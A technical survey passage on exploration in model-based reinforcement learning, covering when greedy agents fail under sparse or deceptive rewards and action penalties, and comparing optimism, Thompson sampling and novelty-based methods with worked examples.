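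Estimates based on random behaviour can be too pessimistic for model-based agents that know the reward function. Many such agents have to learn only the dynamics, as Curi and colleagues assume. They can predict that a sequence of actions leads to the reward without first reaching it by chance. If "forward" does the same thing in every cell of a corridor, the model may learn enough from a few cells. Deep Sea prevents this kind of generalisation because the action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell. The random-behaviour estimate is therefore most reliable when the reward function is unknown or when the crucial transition is unlike anything the agent has seen.

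### Lesser rewards and costs on acting

Random behaviour may find a lesser reward first. Suppose one branch of a maze gives a reward of 1 after three correct choices and another gives 10 after ten. Random behaviour reaches them with probabilities of 1 in 8 and 1 in 1,024 per episode, so it finds the lesser reward first 128 times out of 129. A greedy agent then heads for the reward it has found. The estimate of $p$ should therefore be for the best reward.

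*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such a layout, with an easy low-reward goal beside a harder high-reward one. Its method gradually scales up rewards during training, which gives recent experience more weight. When rewards were scaled up quickly, agents settled for the low-reward goal more often, and continuing random exploration for longer made this less common. The agents were model-free and stored their values in a table, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents with a world model. Still, reducing random exploration early is an obvious risk when a lesser reward is close by.

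The word "deceptive" goes back to David Goldberg's work on genetic algorithms (1987). A genetic algorithm keeps and recombines the parts of solutions that do well on average. A problem is deceptive if those parts lead away from the best solution. Suppose each solution has two bits and the scores are 10 for 11, 9 for 00, 8 for 01 and 0 for 10. Solutions that start with 0 average 8.5 and those that start with 1 average 5, so selection favours 0 as the first bit, although the best solution starts with 1. In reinforcement learning, the misleading parts are the early steps of an episode.

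A designer can look for deception by writing out one successful episode and adding up its rewards step by step. If the running total drops below what the agent could get from some easier behaviour, such as standing still, the agent has to get through that dip before it can learn that the full episode earns more reward. In Deep Sea the dip is only 0.01 in total, but that is enough to make a greedy agent avoid the successful path.

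Costs on acting are the most common source of such dips, because designers add them for good reasons: to save energy, protect motors or produce smooth movement. Suppose success is worth 50, the model gives it a 2% chance, and the effort costs 3. The greedy agent values an attempt at $0.02 \times 50 - 3 = -2$ and stays still. It would make the attempt only if

$$\text{predicted chance of success} \;>\; \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{value of success}},$$

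which here means a chance above 6%. If the true chance is 50%, the agent forgoes an average of 22 per episode and never finds out. Without the cost, any predicted chance above zero would have been enough.

The designer can calculate the right-hand side before training. The left-hand side depends on how the model extrapolates from its first data, and for a rare transition it will usually be low. A penalty also makes noise less effective because, as in the ten-step corridor described earlier, the noise has to override the agent's preferred action at every step.

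### Experiments with action penalties

Curi and colleagues tested the effect of such costs on model-based agents in simulated control tasks. They used rewards of the form

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{state}}(s) - \rho\, c_{\text{action}}(a),$$

where $\rho$ is the action penalty, and compared three strategies at several values of $\rho$. One was greedy exploitation. Another was Thompson sampling, which picks one plausible model per episode and acts as if it were true. The third was their own method, H-UCRL, which plans as if uncertain outcomes will turn out well. In the main comparison, all three learned the dynamics with an ensemble of five neural networks, and each result is an average over five random seeds.

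The first task was the pendulum swing-up described earlier. The agent earns the full reward of 1 per step only when the pendulum is within about 18 degrees of upright and almost still. Each episode lasts 400 steps. With no penalty, all three strategies did equally well, because randomness was enough to find the swing. With a penalty of 0.1, the greedy agent found it in only some runs. With a penalty of 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded.

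Even at the highest penalty, a successful swing-up would earn far more reward than it lost. The penalty is at most 0.2 per step in that setting, so a 100-step swing would lose at most 20, and the remaining 300 steps upright would return at least 240. But on these figures, a greedy agent tries the swing only if its model predicts more than about an 8% chance of success. The threshold is about 4% at a penalty of 0.1, and there is none at 0. This rough calculation fits the pattern of results, though Curi and colleagues did not report the predicted chances.

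Overconfident models don't seem to explain the failure, because the greedy agents' models were at least as uncertain along simulated trajectories as those of H-UCRL. Thompson sampling, which does explore, also failed at a penalty of 0.2, even with an ensemble of 100 networks. In a cart-pole swing-up task, the greedy agent and Thompson sampling similarly fell behind as the penalty rose.

On the robot-arm tasks Reacher and Pusher, all three strategies tied at every penalty. Both rewards fall with the square of the distance to the target, so even a small movement in the right direction increases the reward, and the penalty creates no large flat region where staying still looks best.

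To check this explanation, Curi and colleagues kept the Reacher arm and changed only the reward function. If $d$ is the distance to the target, the new state reward is

$$e^{-d^2/0.45^2},$$

which is 1 at the target, 0.37 at a distance of 0.45 and only 0.02 at 0.9. With this reward, Thompson sampling fell behind H-UCRL along with the greedy agent. As the robot, the episode length and the budget of 50 episodes were the same, this is the clearest evidence in the set that the shape of the reward decides whether greedy is enough.

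Results on Half-Cheetah suggest that reward density alone is not a reliable guide to whether a task needs deliberate exploration. In this task, a two-legged simulated robot earns reward for running forward, up to a speed of 10 metres per second, so nearly every step provides information. H-UCRL still learned faster than the greedy agent at every action penalty, including zero. Curi and colleagues attribute this to the complex coordination that running requires. It may be that a clumsy gait already earns a fair reward and small changes to it make things worse, in which case the reward would be deceptive even without an action penalty. It is hard to know how common this is from five seeds and one such task.

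*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) shows that even a small penalty can stop learning. The study trained agents on MysteryPath, a grid they must cross along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, and reaching the goal within 128 steps earns a reward of 1. The agents are model-free, meaning they adjust their policies directly from experience without learning a dynamics model.

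With no penalty and no exploration bonus, the five types of network with a memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a penalty of $1/128$ for each step off the path, which leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent that has learned the path never incurs it. The success rate fell to 0.00 for every type of network, with ten seeds each. The agents still moved at random until time ran out, but only on tiles they had found to be safe. Ten falls add up to a penalty of about 0.08, so an attempt with ten falls is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above roughly 8%, which is unlikely for an agent early in training.

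Adding either of two novelty bonuses returned the agents to about the success rates they had with the same bonus and no penalty. These rates were 55% to 59% for the best two memory networks and 13% to 17% for the weakest two. One bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, so a bonus apparently doesn't have to exceed the penalty to stop agents from freezing. The agents didn't use a model, so the experiment is evidence about how a reward can affect exploration, but it doesn't show how often a model-based agent would freeze in the same way.

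In a second task, a maze where the agent must remember a cue, a similar penalty on every move did not cause a collapse. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain that the maze has no equivalent state where the agent can rest without penalty. So before adding a penalty, a designer should check whether the agent can avoid it by doing nothing.

### Tasks where greedy is enough

The best-understood case is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state $x_t$ and the control $u_t$ are vectors, and the dynamics and the cost at each step are

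$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. The controller knows $Q$ and $R$ but has to learn the matrices $A$ and $B$. If it knew them, the best control would be $u_t = K x_t$ for a matrix $K$ that it could compute.

Such a system has no rare transition to discover, because the same $A$ and $B$ apply in every state and data from one region carries over to all the others. The cost also rises smoothly in every direction, with no plateau or second local minimum. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that small model errors also matter very little. If a controller treats its estimates of $A$ and $B$ as true and they are off by at most $\varepsilon$, its extra cost per step is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small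 enough.

The learning guarantee is for a greedy controller with added random noise. Without the noise, the data may not be enough to determine $A$ and $B$. If the control is always exactly $K x_t$, the state evolves according to $A + BK$, and different pairs of matrices can give the same sum. With a single state variable and $K = -0.5$, for example, $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ predict the same behaviour as $A = 1.5$ and $B = 2$, because both sums are 0.5. Adding a little noise to the control makes the two predictions differ, so the data can distinguish the pairs.

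The cost of that noise is modest. Over $T$ steps, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds a cost of about $T\sigma^2$. It also reduces the model error to about $1/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, so the loss from acting on an imperfect model is about $T \times 1/(\sigma^2 T) = 1/\sigma^2$. Ignoring constants, the total is

$$\text{regret} \approx T\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

which is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

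Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no algorithm can improve on this $\sqrt{T}$ growth, however it explores. They contrast LQR with problems that have separate, unrelated states, where exploring with the same simple noise can take exponentially long.

The exception has limits. Mania and colleagues note that a greedy controller needs a much more accurate model than a cautious one to guarantee stability, so the first data may have to come from a safe controller. The guarantee also applies only to a controller that acts on a single best estimate. As the turn-off phenomenon showed, a controller that averages over its uncertainty can make its inputs too small to learn from. Real machines are also only approximately linear, usually within a limited range. A pendulum near the upright position is close to linear, so greedy control should learn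 to balance it, but the guarantee does not cover swinging it up from the bottom.

Outside linear systems, dense reward is the most common reason greedy learning works. Kaushik and colleagues point out that PILCO and Black-DROPS implicitly assume that most states carry a positive or negative reward, which is true of balancing a pole or following a set trajectory. In the corridor, random behaviour needs about a million episodes if the only reward is at the end. Adding a reward after the tenth fork cuts this to about 2,000, with about 1,000 to find the first reward and another 1,000 to find the second while repeating the first ten choices. If every correct choice earns a reward, the agent makes one wrong guess per fork on average and reaches the end in about 21 episodes.

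However, a frequent reward has to encourage progress. Malegaonkar and colleagues compared two such rewards on MysteryPath. One rewarded each advance along the hidden path and, without any bonus, raised the best network's success rate from 16% under the sparse reward to 75%. The other gave a tiny reward for stepping back onto familiar tiles, and the success rates of all five memory networks fell to between 2% and 7%. Adding one of the novelty bonuses to the progress reward lowered the best network's success rate to 61%, so deliberate exploration can hurt when the reward already guides the agent well.

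| Feature of the task | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour should reach the best reward many times within the budget, with no dip on the way | Try greedy with random action noise first | Pendulum at zero penalty |
| Success needs a long run of correct choices, and mistakes are final | Explore deliberately | Deep Sea |
| A lesser reward is much easier to reach | Explore deliberately, or at least keep the noise going for longer | *Reward Inflation* trap test |
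| Acting has a cost, resting is free, and reward is sparse | Explore deliberately, even if noise solved the task without the cost | Pendulum at penalty 0.2; MysteryPath |
| Reward rises steadily with progress | Greedy is usually enough | Reacher and Pusher |
| Reward is dense, but good behaviour needs complex coordination | Uncertain; compare both | Half-Cheetah |
| Dynamics are close to linear and costs quadratic | Greedy with a little noise | Proofs for the linear-quadratic regulator |

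## Exploring through optimism about the model

An agent that explores deliberately needs a rule for choosing which untested actions to try. Under optimism, the best-studied rule, the agent acts as if the most rewarding model still compatible with its data were true.

In the room example, a safe action pays 1 and a door leads to a reward of 100 with a chance of 5%, which the agent doesn't know. The greedy agent valued the door at its best estimate of that chance. An optimistic agent uses the highest chance that its data leave plausible. After $n$ failures and no success, the 95% upper bound $u_n$ is the chance at which that many failures would have a probability of just 5%:

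$$(1-u_n)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The agent then values the door at about $300/n$ and keeps trying it until this value falls below 1, after 299 straight failures. If each try has a true 5% chance of success, the probability of that many straight failures is about one in 4.6 million, compared with 60% for the ten failures that made the greedy agent give up.

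If the door never opens, the agent wastes 299 steps, three times as many as the greedy agent with a uniform prior. But if the door is at least as good as the safe action, it has at least a 1% chance of opening on each try, and the agent has at most a 5% chance of giving up before seeing it open. This guarantee doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prior.

In general, let $\mathcal{M}_n$ be the set of models that are still plausible after $n$ episodes. The optimistic agent chooses

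$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}_n} J(p,\pi).$$

The exploit-only rule averages a policy's return over the plausible models, whereas the optimistic rule takes the maximum. This matters because an agent tries policies whose returns it overestimates, which corrects the error, but avoids those it underestimates and so doesn't collect the data to correct them. If the optimistic model is right about the return of its policy, the agent can't do better, since no plausible model predicts a higher return. If it is wrong, the agent earns less than predicted, and the new data shrink the set of plausible models.

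### Counting tries in small problems

When states and actions are few, the agent can keep a record for each pair. Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990, learns a world model while it acts and plans with that model. In a simple version called Dyna-Q, the model stores the latest outcome of each action in each state, and the agent replays stored outcomes between real steps to update its estimates of return. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the stored reward during planning:

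$$r_{\text{plan}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\tau(s,a)},$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. The online guide *Chapter 10 Dyna-Q+* justifies the square root by the intuition that doubt about a transition grows with time, but less than proportionally. Mahmood (2020), in *Planning, Learning and Acting*, lists a further change: the planner may also consider actions that the agent has never tried in a state it has visited.

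The usual test is a maze in which a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. By then the agent has found a path to the goal, and its model still has a wall where the shortcut is. Without the bonus, it has no reason to check the wall again. Weatherwax repeated the experiment with 0, 5 and 50 planning updates, and Dyna-Q+ collected more total reward than Dyna-Q in every case.

The bonus works better for changing environments than for rare transitions. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the agent in the room example would retry the door about every 120 steps and first reach the room after roughly 2,400 steps, not much sooner than with 1% random noise. Its model also keeps only the latest outcome of trying the door, so the first failure after a success erases the room from the model. Dyna-Q+ has a much larger advantage over noise when the door is at the end of a corridor, because planning carries the bonus back along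 the corridor and so directs the agent to the door.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, count tries instead of elapsed time. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark every pair of state and action as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair leads to a fictitious state where every action pays the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$.
2. Compute the best policy for this model over the next $T$ steps, and follow it for $T$ steps or until a pair becomes known.
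3. When the agent has tried a pair often enough, mark it as known, replace the fiction with the observed frequencies and plan again.

The agent never has to decide whether to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the best policy in the fictitious model is either close to the best in the real environment or likely to reach an unknown state-action pair soon. With high probability, the agent therefore gets close to the best average reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. Exploring with random noise can take exponentially many steps, as in Deep Sea. The proof assumes that the agent always recognises which state it is in and knows $R_{\max}$ in advance.

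The proof for R-max requires a threshold of at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ tries for $N$ states and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$. With two states, $T = 1$, $R_{\max} = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 512 million tries, so a designer has to pick a smaller threshold by hand. The right choice depends on how rare the important transition is, because R-max becomes a greedy agent as soon as it reaches the threshold. With a threshold of ten, it misses the 5% door 60% of the time, just as the greedy agent does. To bring the risk below 1%, the threshold must be about $4.6/q$ for a transition of probability $q$. That means 90 tries for the door and about 4,600 for a latch that gives way once in 1,000 pulls.

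UCRL2 avoids this sudden switch. It keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for every pair, narrows the ranges as data arrive, and plans with the most rewarding model inside them. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, up to logarithmic factors, its regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions per state. The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps that the agent needs to get from any state to any other if it takes the fastest policy. They also show that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on every problem.

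Rare transitions affect the bound through the diameter $D$. If a room is accessible only through a door that opens once in 20 tries, $D$ is at least 20, and with the stiff latch it is at least 1,000. If some state can't be reached from another, $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Still, the bound grows more slowly with $T$ than that of R-max, whose guarantee, according to Curi and colleagues, translates into regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

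### Imaginary controls

With continuous states, the agent can't keep a count for each one, and searching over all plausible models is generally intractable. Curi and colleagues' method, H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), turns the search into an ordinary planning problem. Its model gives a mean prediction $\mu(s,a)$ for the next state and a matrix $\Sigma(s,a)$ of standard deviations that express epistemic uncertainty. H-UCRL then writes each plausible dynamics function as

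$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad \eta(s,a) \in [-1,1]^p,$$

where $p$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations count as plausible. The value of $\eta$ decides where in the plausible range the next state lands. The planner treats $\eta$ as $p$ extra controls that carry no penalty, and it chooses them together with the real ones to maximise the return. Any planner for greedy agents can do this. In the real environment, the agent carries out only the real actions.

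Suppose a robot arm's model predicts that a pull moves the drawer by 0 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and $\beta$ is 2. The planner can then plan as if each pull moves the drawer 4 cm, or 32 cm after eight pulls. If an open drawer is worth the effort, the arm starts pulling. If the drawer stays shut, the standard deviation might shrink to 0.1 cm, and the imaginary controls could then move the drawer by only 0.2 cm per pull.

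In the pendulum task, the planner found an imagined swing-up in the first episode, and over the next few episodes the real trajectories came to match the imagined ones. This is how H-UCRL solved the task even at the highest action penalty.

Curi and colleagues prove that after $T$ episodes of $N$ steps each, the regret is at most of order

$$L_\sigma^N\,\beta_{T-1}^N\,\sqrt{T\,N^3\,I_T}.$$

Here $L_\sigma$ measures how sharply the model's uncertainty can change between neighbouring states, and $I_T$ measures how much uncertainty could remain under the least helpful data. The proof needs three main assumptions:

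- The true dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state or action has a proportionately limited effect. The noise must also rarely produce extreme values.
- The model is calibrated. With high probability, the true prediction lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean for every state and action, in every episode.
- The model's predictions, the policies and the reward are Lipschitz continuous too.

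For Gaussian processes with common settings, $I_T$ grows slowly enough for the average regret to shrink to zero. But the regret bound has the episode length in an exponent, so even if $L_\sigma\beta$ were only 1.1, a 400-step pendulum episode would give a factor of about $4 \times 10^{16}$. The bound therefore shows that the agent learns eventually, but gives almost no indication of how soon. The continuity assumption also fits poorly with a latch that suddenly releases.

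A more practical limitation of H-UCRL is that it assumes the agent knows the reward function. If the agent has to learn the function and has seen only zero rewards, it will probably predict rewards close to zero everywhere, so no imagined outcome looks better than any other. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) addresses this with a single Gaussian process that predicts the next state and the reward together. The agent can then imagine plausible transitions that also plausibly lead to high reward. The paper reports much faster learning in tasks with sparse rewards, action penalties or hard-to-explore regions.

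### Paying the agent for uncertainty

Sukhija and colleagues' method, SOMBRL (November 2025), avoids the extra controls. It plans with the model's mean prediction $\mu_n$ and adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty to the reward:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_n\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right].$$

The vector $\sigma_n$ contains the standard deviation for each state variable, and $\lambda_n$ is the weight of the bonus. In the earlier example, an attempt carries a penalty of 3 and a predicted 2% chance of a reward of 50, so the greedy agent values it at −2. Any bonus above 2 would make the agent try, and the bonus would shrink as the model learned what happens.

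This bonus makes the planner optimistic because the model's uncertainty along a policy's trajectory limits how far the policy's return in the mean model can be from its real return. Sukhija and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\lambda_n$, the sum of reward and bonus is, with high probability, at least the true return for every policy. The proof assumes bounded rewards and dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent. Their regret bound is smaller than that of Curi and colleagues, for equally general noise, by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues tune $\lambda_n$ automatically.

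Adding the bonus to Dreamer made little difference on most image-based tasks. It clearly helped in a finger-spinning task and in the Atari game *Venture*, which has sparse rewards and where ordinary Dreamer earned nothing. These results fit the idea that most benchmark tasks don't need deliberate exploration.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled model car had 20 real trials to learn to park with a drifting manoeuvre for a sparse reward. The optimistic version learned to do it. The greedy version, with the same kind of model, succeeded in only one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the start. In simulation, the two did equally well with a dense reward, but their performance diverged as the reward became sparser, which suggests that exploration explains the difference on the real car. Five attempts are few, but staying at the start is the failure that a greedy agent's preference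 for safe inaction would produce.

SOMBRL pays for all uncertainty, including uncertainty that has no bearing on the task. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2021), pay only for uncertainty about the return. Their agent, LOVE, has an ensemble of latent world models, each with its own reward model and critic, and maximises

$$\mu_G + \beta\,\sigma_G,$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average of the predicted returns and $\sigma_G$ their standard deviation. A simulated walker trained this way learned little about the details of falling over, because the models already agreed that falling leads to low reward.

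Seyde and colleagues also tested LOVE in a trap with a narrow exit and no reward anywhere. Over 100,000 steps and three runs per setting, LOVE escaped more often than Dreamer or the same agent with $\beta = 0$. They found that without optimism, the models could all come to predict zero reward, and the agent would act on that prediction without checking it.

### Biasing the model towards reward

Kumar and Becker's remedy from 1982, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, builds the optimism into the model. As Mete and colleagues describe it, the agent chooses the model

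$$p_t = \arg\max_{p}\,\big[\,F_t(p) + \alpha(t)\,J_{\max}(p)\,\big]$$

and then follows the best policy for it. The fit $F_t(p)$ is the average log-probability that model $p$ gives to the $t$ transitions seen so far, and $J_{\max}(p)$ is the highest expected return that any policy could earn if $p$ were true. UCRL2 takes the most rewarding model within a fixed distance of the data, whereas this method charges a price for distance.

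The weight $\alpha(t)$ must go to zero, but slowly enough that $t\,\alpha(t)$ goes to infinity. In the room example, suppose that $\alpha(t) = 0.01/\sqrt{t}$ and the door never opens. The agent prefers a model in which the door is worth trying as long as the door has failed to open fewer than about $0.86\sqrt{t}$ times. It will therefore have tried the door about 86 times after 10,000 steps and 860 times after a million. Because $t\,\alpha(t)$ keeps growing, the agent always comes back to the door and would eventually find a room if there were one. Because $\alpha(t)$ shrinks, the share of steps it wastes falls from 0.9% after 10,000 steps to 0.09% after a million. Kumar and Becker proved that, averaged over time, such an agent converges to an optimal policy.

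For decades the method was practical only in small problems, since it requires a search over models and policies together. Mete and colleagues' *Optimistic World Models* (February 2026) replaces the search with an extra loss that the agent adds to the ordinary training of its world model:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} = -\alpha(t)\sum_{\ell} A_\ell\,\log p_\phi(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\; -\; \eta\sum_{\ell} H\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\big).$$

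The sums run over the steps of an imagined rollout, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the dynamics model. The advantage $A_\ell$ is positive if the rollout turned out better than the critic predicted from state $s_\ell$, and negative if worse. Minimising the loss therefore makes imagined transitions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. Dreamer trains its actor in the same way, except that the actor's loss changes the probabilities of actions. The last term is the entropy $H$ of the predicted next state, with a small weight $\eta$ (unrelated to H-UCRL's controls). It stops the predicted distribution from narrowing too early.

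Real data can correct the bias on familiar transitions, but there is little data on rare ones, so the bias probably affects those most. This would explain how the method can work without an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

The bias has to be mild. Mete and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.0001$ throughout. At 0.1, performance collapsed on a sparse-reward task of swinging up a pole on a cart, presumably because the agent was planning with an overly optimistic model. The 1982 theory requires the weight to go to zero, so its convergence proof doesn't cover the deep-learning version, which keeps $\alpha$ constant.

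Mete and colleagues compared an optimistic version of Dreamer with the original on two Atari games with very sparse rewards, running them for 40 million steps. In *Private Eye*, the optimistic version earned nearly twice the original's average return. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached the same score with less data but didn't find anything that the original couldn't.

### Thompson sampling

The main alternative to optimism is Thompson sampling. Before each episode, the agent draws one model at random, with more probable models more likely to be chosen, and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. Sometimes that policy includes an untested action, so the agent tries it.

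With a uniform prior on the door's chance of opening, the probability of drawing a chance above 1% after $n$ failures is $0.99^{n+1}$, so the agent tries the door on 90% of its steps after ten failures and on 5% after 299. It never stops trying, so it can't permanently rule out a room that exists. If the door never opens, the agent makes about 460 tries in its first 10,000 steps.

Thompson sampling also differs from the averaging in PETS, though both may use the same ensemble. When four networks estimated a zero chance of reaching the room and a fifth estimated 4%, the averaging agent never tried the door. A Thompson agent draws the fifth network about one time in five, and tries the door whenever it does.

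In theory, Thompson sampling does about as well as optimism, so Curi and colleagues investigated why it failed on the pendulum with action penalties. The sampled models gave low imagined returns, so overly optimistic models were not the cause. The networks' one-step predictions also still differed from one another. With ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks and a penalty of 0.1, the agent solved the task in one run out of five. Changing how the training data was divided among the networks made no difference, and neither did using approximate Gaussian processes.

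In the most informative test, Curi and colleagues saved the five networks H-UCRL had trained after the first episode and optimised a separate policy for each. None of the five policies produced a swing-up, although H-UCRL, which could choose freely within the networks' combined uncertainty, always did. Their explanation is that different networks may be optimistic in different regions, and no single network is optimistic all the way to the goal. H-UCRL can in effect switch between networks at every step, while Thompson sampling has to keep one for the whole episode.

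The difference grows quickly with the length of the manoeuvre. Suppose that at each of ten steps, one network in five predicts the helpful outcome, independently of the other steps. The chance that a given network predicts it at all ten is one in $5^{10}$, or about one in 10 million. Curi and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling needs models that vary realistically over whole trajectories, while H-UCRL needs only one-step predictions with well-calibrated uncertainty. Their evidence comes mainly from the pendulum, but the argument applies to any long sequence of uncertain steps.

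The methods also behave differently when the agent has to learn the reward function and has seen no reward yet:

| Method | What drives exploration | Does it explore while all learned rewards are zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q+ | Time since the last try | Yes |
| R-max | Too few tries of a state and action | Yes |
| UCRL2 | Transition probabilities that the data leave open | Yes, if it treats rewards as uncertain too |
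| H-UCRL | Spread of one-step predictions | No |
| SOMBRL | Spread of one-step predictions, paid as a bonus | Yes |
| LOVE | Disagreement about the return | Yes, until the models agree on zero |
| *Optimistic World Models* | Imagined transitions that beat the critic's estimate | Hardly, because the advantages are close to zero |
| Thompson sampling | Differences between plausible models | Only if some of them predict a reward |

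### Computation, over-exploration and calibration

Computation was long the main objection to optimism. H-UCRL made it practical for moderate problems, but it adds a control for each state variable. Half-Cheetah goes from 6 controls to 23, and a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables would go from 21 to 88. A planner that copes badly with the larger problem can lose the benefit of optimism. In Sukhija and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian processes, H-UCRL needed about three times the computing time of SOMBRL and still did worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of its optimisation. The newer methods need much less computation. Training the optimistic version of Dreamer on one Atari game took 138 minutes, compared with 115 for the standard version.

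The objection that optimism explores too much is harder to dismiss. With 1,000 doors that never open, an agent with a 95% bound would waste 299,000 steps, and a flexible model allows for many such doors. Zhang measures this with the eluder dimension $d_E$, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each can surprise an agent that has seen all the earlier ones. Standard regret bounds for optimism and Thompson sampling are of order $\sqrt{d_E T}$. Even for a one-layer neural network with $d$ state and action variables, $d_E$ can grow at least as fast as $T^{d-1}$. With three variables, the bound is then of order $T^{1.5}$, which is worse than the regret of an agent that never learns.

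Zhang also found signs of the problem in practice. On chains of 8 and 15 states, a Thompson agent kept exploring in the wrong direction as well as the right one. Zhang's alternative, CDPO, first finds the best policy for the best-fitting model, then improves the average return over plausible models without moving far from that policy. CDPO had lower regret on the chains, although it stayed much less certain about the wrong direction. On Half-Cheetah, it learned faster than H-UCRL and reached a higher return.

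Curi and colleagues found that H-UCRL did better than greedy exploitation on the same task, so optimism may well be better than no exploration even if it explores too much. But CDPO seems unlikely to solve the rare-transition problem. Zhang proves that its expected regret is at most three times the bound for Thompson sampling, which is hard to reconcile with the room example. Once the door's chance is below 1% under both the best-fitting model and the average over models, both of CDPO's steps choose the safe action, and no new data it collects can change that choice.

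A better reply to the objection is to make optimism more selective or milder. Successors of UCRL2 have tighter confidence ranges, LOVE ignores uncertainty that cannot affect the return, and *Optimistic World Models* uses a tiny optimistic bias. None of these changes helps if a single try can do lasting damage, as when a robot breaks the handle while testing it. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that their results matter mainly where the agent can reach any state from any other.

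Most of these methods also depend on calibrated uncertainty. The agent acts almost greedily if the standard deviations are too small and over-explores if they are too large. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not calibrated in general and recommend recalibrating them on data, but this data can only come from places the agent has been. Latent world models add further difficulties. The 2026 method avoids explicit uncertainty estimates, but its $\alpha$ plays a similar role, and Mete and colleagues say that a fixed value is probably too simple.

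### When the model doesn't register that anything is unknown

Optimism can only act on uncertainty that the model represents. Suppose five networks learn from a million transitions in which the drawer stayed shut, and all five predict that it will also stay shut when the arm pulls the handle, which it has never touched. The networks then barely disagree about a pull. H-UCRL multiplies its imaginary controls by that disagreement, so they can't open the drawer. SOMBRL gives almost no bonus for a pull, and a Thompson agent samples from five models that make nearly the same prediction about it. Raising $\beta$ or $\lambda$ mostly gives more weight to uncertainty about other things.

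The loss in *Optimistic World Models* has a similar limitation. It can make a transition more probable only after that transition has occurred in an imagined rollout. If the model gives the drawer a one-in-a-million chance of opening per pull, the drawer has only about a 10% chance of opening at least once in 100,000 imagined pulls. The entropy term helps by keeping predictions broad, but it doesn't favour an open drawer over other unlikely outcomes.

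Counting tries has the advantage that an untried action has a count of zero whatever the model predicts, but it requires the agent to tell states apart, as R-max assumes it can. If a camera-based model represents "gripper on the handle" and "gripper beside the handle" as the same internal state, pulling beside the handle raises the count for both, and the agent marks pulling the handle as known without ever having done it.

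The stiff latch is different because the arm has plenty of data there and the rare outcome is a matter of chance. Suppose each pull has a reward of −1 and opening the drawer has a reward of 10,000. If one pull in 1,000 succeeds, the average gain is 9 per pull. An agent that acts on a 95% upper bound for the chance of opening would keep pulling through about 30,000 failures. In an ensemble that predicts the drawer's average movement, the predictions would converge on almost no movement long before that. The ensemble's optimism allows for errors in the average, but an average can't represent a drawer that nearly always stays shut and occasionally flies open.

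## Exploring through novelty and curiosity

An optimistic agent has no reason to try opening a drawer when its model confidently predicts that the drawer will stay shut. Novelty and curiosity methods avoid this problem by seeking new experience whether or not the model predicts a reward. A robot arm that has only moved on the left side of its workspace goes to the right because it hasn't been there, and it may touch the drawer's handle on the way.

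These methods are also useful when rewards are deceptive, since an agent that ignores reward for a while does not avoid early steps just because they lower it.

### Novelty search and Go-Explore

The idea of searching for novelty comes from evolutionary robotics, where a program repeatedly selects and varies a population of robot controllers. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that selecting the highest-scoring controllers can prevent success when the score is deceptive. Their alternative, novelty search, selects the controllers whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced. The designer decides how to describe behaviour, for instance by where the robot ends up. A controller's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours so far.

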